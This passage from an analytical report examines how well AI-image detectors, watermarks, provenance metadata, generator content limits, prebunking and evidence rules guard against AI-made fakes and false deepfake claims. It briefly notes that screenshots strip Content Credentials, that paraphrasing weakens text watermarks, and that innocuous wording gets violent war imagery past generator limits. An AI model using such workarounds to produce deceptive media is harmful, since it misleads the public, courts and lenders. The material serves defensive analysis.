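| Kimi-K3 | General-purpose model | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | General-purpose model | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| B-Free | Image detector | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| FakeVLM | Forensic language model | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
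| PGC | Image detector | 15.5% | 14.6% | 50.5% |

FakeVLM caught the most fakes of any system but also flagged about half of the genuine photographs as fake. Of the 600 fakes, 222 (37%) passed as real with at least three quarters of the systems, so running several detectors on the same image would often not help.

Scores on older benchmarks are a poor guide to this performance. PE-518, a detector that Yu and colleagues built as a baseline, averaged 95% on eight earlier collections and 61% on theirs. One of the eight came from *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou and Papadopoulou, 2025), which had already found that detectors did well on controlled benchmarks and struggled with images from social media. PE-518 still scored 91% on that collection, probably because the AI images in it came from accounts and communities that openly shared AI-made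 work. People showing off a generator have little reason to choose pictures that pass for press photographs.

Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues found the original photographs for 20 edited images, and in 17 of these pairs most systems accepted both versions. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but one of them is a clear example of forged evidence. The Chinese outlet Dazhong News reported that someone had edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph of a shop front and submitted it for a fire safety check as evidence that a hazard was gone. In this pair, none of the 24 systems accepted the original and rejected the edit.

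Some of the general-purpose models' lead comes from clues outside the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped the captions and interface out of 126 posts, these models caught 12.8 percentage points fewer fakes on average, while the image detectors caught five percentage points more. GPT-5.6-sol labelled a picture of a train as fake because it carried Sora's visible watermark, then labelled the same picture as real without the watermark. Kimi-K3 labelled a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly because it had information that the sign had survived. Such information can help a fact-checker with a public event, but models don't have it for private matters, such as what someone earned in a particular month.

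The catch rate for fakes in general may be lower than these figures, because the test included only images already documented as AI-made. However, the researchers turned off the general-purpose models' step-by-step reasoning or set it low where possible, and the models might do better with more reasoning.

When fakes are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag more genuine images than fake ones. Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 images, 100 of which are fake. At Gemini's detection and false-alarm rates, it would catch 60 of the fakes but also flag about 155 genuine photographs, so nearly three quarters of the flagged images would be genuine. A flag is therefore better treated as a reason to look for the original or another witness than as proof that an image is fake.

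AI-generated documents can be harder to detect than other AI-generated images. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 545 photographs of documents, including receipts and tickets, 545 ordinary photographs, and AI versions of both made with the same generators. With each detector set to accept 95% of the genuine images, the best one caught 73% of the ordinary AI images but only 59% of the AI documents. All six were worse at ranking fakes as more suspicious than genuine images when the images were documents, though the two weakest caught slightly more AI documents than ordinary AI images.

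Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to page layout. Much of a receipt is blank paper, where a generator leaves few traces, and many detectors examine only a crop from the middle of the image. Areas dense with text contain more traces, and when the researchers used text density to guide training, they beat the best existing method by 8.9 points of mean accuracy. *TextFake* (2026) tested 17 detection methods on 20,000 screenshots and pictures of paper. Fu and colleagues report that it also found detection failures, although its mixture of image types makes the cause harder to isolate.

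A detector's threshold matters to a lender as much as the share of forgeries it catches. A detector that accepts 95% of genuine documents would flag 50 of every 1,000 honest applicants, and the lender would have to call their employers. The lender could instead call every applicant's employer, which would work equally well whether a payslip was forged with AI or in Photoshop.

People cannot be relied on to spot fakes by eye any better than software does. Marchal and colleagues cite a 2024 study, whose title begins "As good as a coin toss", of how well people detect synthetic media. Specialists recognized the Pentagon picture as fake by its misplaced fence, but better generators make fewer such mistakes. Detection by software or by eye also does little against content farms, because knowing that AI wrote a guidebook does not show whether the restaurants it lists are still open.

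### Watermarks and provenance metadata

A watermark is a trace that the developer adds to a model's output on purpose. Google's SynthID makes small changes to an image that people do not notice but matching software can recognise. For text, a developer can make the model slightly more likely to choose certain words, so that software can find a statistical pattern in a long enough passage. Paraphrasing or translating the passage replaces many of those words, which weakens the pattern.

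Content Credentials are metadata attached to a file, which Marchal and Xu describe as a tamper-resistant record of how someone made and edited it. A camera or editing program signs the record cryptographically, so if someone later changes the file, it no longer matches the signature. The record helps an honest photographer show where a picture came from, but a forger can take a screenshot, which produces a new file without the record.

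A missing mark therefore proves very little. The picture may be genuine, its generator may not add marks, or someone may have removed the mark. A mark that is present is stronger evidence, but only that a particular tool was involved. In one image from Yu and colleagues' collection, which shows somebody arriving at a hospital, fact-checkers found an invisible watermark from AI enhancement. That watermark alone cannot distinguish a sharpened photograph of a real arrival from an invented one, but it gave the fact-checkers evidence about a plausible picture, which is more than most detectors could have offered.

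Marks also help the public only if platforms show them. Marchal and Xu wrote in 2024 that YouTube had begun to require creators to disclose realistic synthetic material, and that Google required similar disclosure in election advertisements. Both rules depend largely on uploaders being honest. In October 2023, Bloomberg used a detector built by Hany Farid to identify five AI-made images about the Israel-Hamas war on X, formerly Twitter. Only one carried a warning label, although X's policy banned synthetic media likely to confuse people and cause harm. Five images are too few to show how often X labels such material, but they show that a platform with a policy can still leave obvious candidates unlabelled.

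The EU's AI Act has pushed developers towards marking their output. Mike Masnick wrote on the technology blog Techdirt in August 2026 that Anthropic watermarks the text of its model Claude to comply with the law, and that Google seems to do something similar with Gemini. He objects that the law targets a threat that "never really materialized" and that it will mostly burden people who use the tools properly. The first objection goes too far for images, since fact-checkers now deal with AI fakes every month. The second is stronger for text, because a student who polishes an essay with Claude ends up with a watermark, but a content farm can avoid one by switching to a model without watermarks.

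### Limits on what models will produce

Developers can also try to prevent fakes by removing material from the training data or blocking certain prompts. Marchal and colleagues thought this suited some kinds of misuse, such as sexual images, better than others. A model can recognise a request for a nude picture of a celebrity, but a request for a picture of a flooded street looks the same whether it comes from a novelist or a propagandist. Marchal and colleagues also noted that many of their cases did not clearly break the tools' terms of service.

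Forgers can easily make fake war pictures without breaking an image generator's rules. Andy Carvin of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab told Bloomberg that generators usually restrict violent content, but that it was simple to ask for children standing in rubble after an airstrike. Such a request contains no gore, and the deception comes later, when someone posts the result as a photograph from Gaza.

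Identity documents are a better target for refusals, because few people have an innocent need for a realistic passport in an invented name. The models' own limits may also offer some protection. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested several publicly available generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana, and found that they imitated the surface appearance of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features. Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that would pass a forensic examination.

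Such an examination helps only where somebody carries it out. An OnlyFake picture got past a cryptocurrency exchange's check, and OnlyFake's templates supplied the layout, which a generator alone might have got wrong. A generator that refused to draw passports would not have stopped the business, because the template's photo space needed only an ordinary portrait of a nonexistent person.

Refusals also apply only to models whose developers control access. Fu and colleagues made their AI receipts and tickets partly with Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which anyone can download and run without a company checking the prompts. For high-risk uses, Marchal and colleagues suggest restricting specific capabilities where other measures fall short. They acknowledge that this is difficult because photorealism is among the capabilities developers are working hardest to improve, and most people who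 want it are not forgers.

### Prebunking

Prebunking means warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. Marchal and colleagues recommend extending it to AI-made deception, because many cases exploit people's reasonable expectation that what they see is authentic. Their evidence is a 2022 study by Roozenbeek and colleagues, *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. Marchal and Xu add that Jigsaw has made prebunking videos and shown that such campaigns work "at scale". Jigsaw has an interest in that conclusion, and one of its researchers, Beth Goldberg, is an author of both the 2022 study and the taxonomy.

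The study appeared in August 2022, before AI fakes were common, so it is evidence about manipulation in general. The lesson may carry over to emotional political images. A viewer who has learned to notice scapegoating might be more careful with a picture of a migrant camp in a national park, whether it is AI-generated or staged. It would not help a loan officer detect a fake payslip, which makes no emotional appeal and looks just like a genuine one.

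A campaign that warns people only that pictures may be fake could make them doubt genuine pictures too.

### The liar's dividend

Anyone caught on a recording can exploit such doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". Marchal and colleagues had already seen examples by 2024, and cite a news report on an Indian politician who said scandalous audio clips were deepfakes. The denial takes no effort or money, but other people have to spend both time and money testing the recording.

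A faulty detector can provide the same benefit, even if nobody lies. In October 2023, Israel's official Twitter account posted a photograph of what it said was the burnt corpse of a baby killed in Hamas's attack. A free online detector labelled the photograph as AI-generated, but 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reports that Farid saw no sign of this. According to Bloomberg, the detector belonged to a start-up called Optic, and its result led to widespread scepticism online. Farid's judgement was about how the image was made, and does not confirm everything officials said about the attack at the time.

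The mistake seems to have persisted. The OECD's *AI-Generated Image Shared as War Propaganda in Israel-Hamas Conflict*, an entry in its incident monitor, states that the commentator Ben Shapiro shared an AI-generated picture of a "burnt Jewish baby", and that detection tools had "confirmed" it as fake. The description and date strongly suggest that this is the same photograph. The entry is classed as a realised harm, like the monitor's entry on the Pentagon hoax, so any tally of AI fakes based on the monitor would include the error.

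Henry Ajder, a deepfake specialist, told Bloomberg that unreliable detection without context does more harm than no detection at all, because it gives "the illusion of there being a path to truth". That may be too strong as a general rule, since a fact-checker who knows a tool's error rate can learn something from it. But it fits this case well, because most people who saw Optic's verdict didn't know how often the software was wrong.

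Some denials were deliberate. An analysis for Bloomberg by the AI company Accrete found five accounts in a Hamas-aligned network that regularly dismissed real footage from Israel as AI-generated. Carvin said people commonly responded to genuine images by just writing "Deepfake!" and ending the conversation. These reports show that people repeatedly make such denials, but not how often the denials change anyone's mind.

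### Courts

Readers of a social media post don't have to decide whether a doubtful picture is real, but a court has to decide whether to admit it as evidence. In 2025, a California trial court dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* after the plaintiffs submitted screenshots, audio and video testimony that it suspected AI had created or altered. Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* that the people in the videos spoke and moved their faces with little expression, which helped raise the court's suspicions. But Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator, told Mach that reported cases offer "false comfort", because successful deepfakes go undetected.

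The US federal rules of evidence leave authenticity to judges, juries and cross-examination, according to an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The rules therefore rely on people being able to tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least to recognise when they cannot. The detection studies give little reason for confidence that people can do either.

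Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from someone who knows the scene is often enough. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a proposed Rule 901(c) for items that may be AI-generated. The objecting party would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated all or part of the item. If that party succeeds, the party offering the item would have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Testimony that would normally be enough may then be insufficient, because an honest witness can mistake a deepfake for a real recording.

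The first step is meant to limit the liar's dividend, since a bare accusation would not force the other side to prove that every recording is real. Most federal judges already seem to agree. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* describes a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, which suggests that an objection supported only by the word "deepfake" would fail in most courtrooms. The committee adds that judges can stop lawyers from baselessly arguing that nothing can be trusted. In one case it cites, *Lee v. City of Troy*, a court set aside a verdict for the defendant after defence counsel called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis.

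The draft has two weaknesses as a remedy for falsification. It applies only when a party objects, so it doesn't help against a forgery the other side doesn't suspect. It also covers only generative AI, although the OnlyFake case showed how hard it can be to establish which tool made a document. A litigant who could prove that an invoice was probably altered, but not that AI altered it, would have to rely on the ordinary rule. The committee plans to seek advice on whether to cover all AI, but that change would still not cover forgeries made by hand.

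The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules is holding the draft back for now. According to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the committee had worked on the issue at six meetings by May 2026 without approving a text. It then decided that an amendment was not yet warranted because few courts were known to have dealt with deepfakes. In the survey, only 15 of 931 judges (1.6%) reported a deepfake issue, though that figure leaves out any fakes that nobody challenged. The committee still wants a finished rule ready because the technology changes much faster than rules can be made.

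The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needed the new rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. That month, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause problems for American courts, and OpenAI said that courts might have no reliable way to spot them, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports. OpenAI's warning is notable because the company makes some of the tools and would know if it had a dependable detector. Even so, officials are "inching toward mothballing" their wider project on AI and evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

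Canada has chosen guidance instead of a new rule. Its existing legislation presumes that an electronic record is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. A deepfake stored on a working laptop would meet that condition, as the litigator Kelly Friedman told Mach. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises non-binding advice from the council, a body of senior judges. The advice gives equal attention to fake exhibits and to false claims that genuine exhibits are fake. It advises judges to weigh a claim of fakery against the rest of the evidence, rather than accept it merely because the technology exists or dismiss it without considering it.

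The council's example is *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case about police body camera footage. The court accepted that deepfake technology was real and improving, but rejected the claim that someone had manipulated the footage, because nothing supported it.
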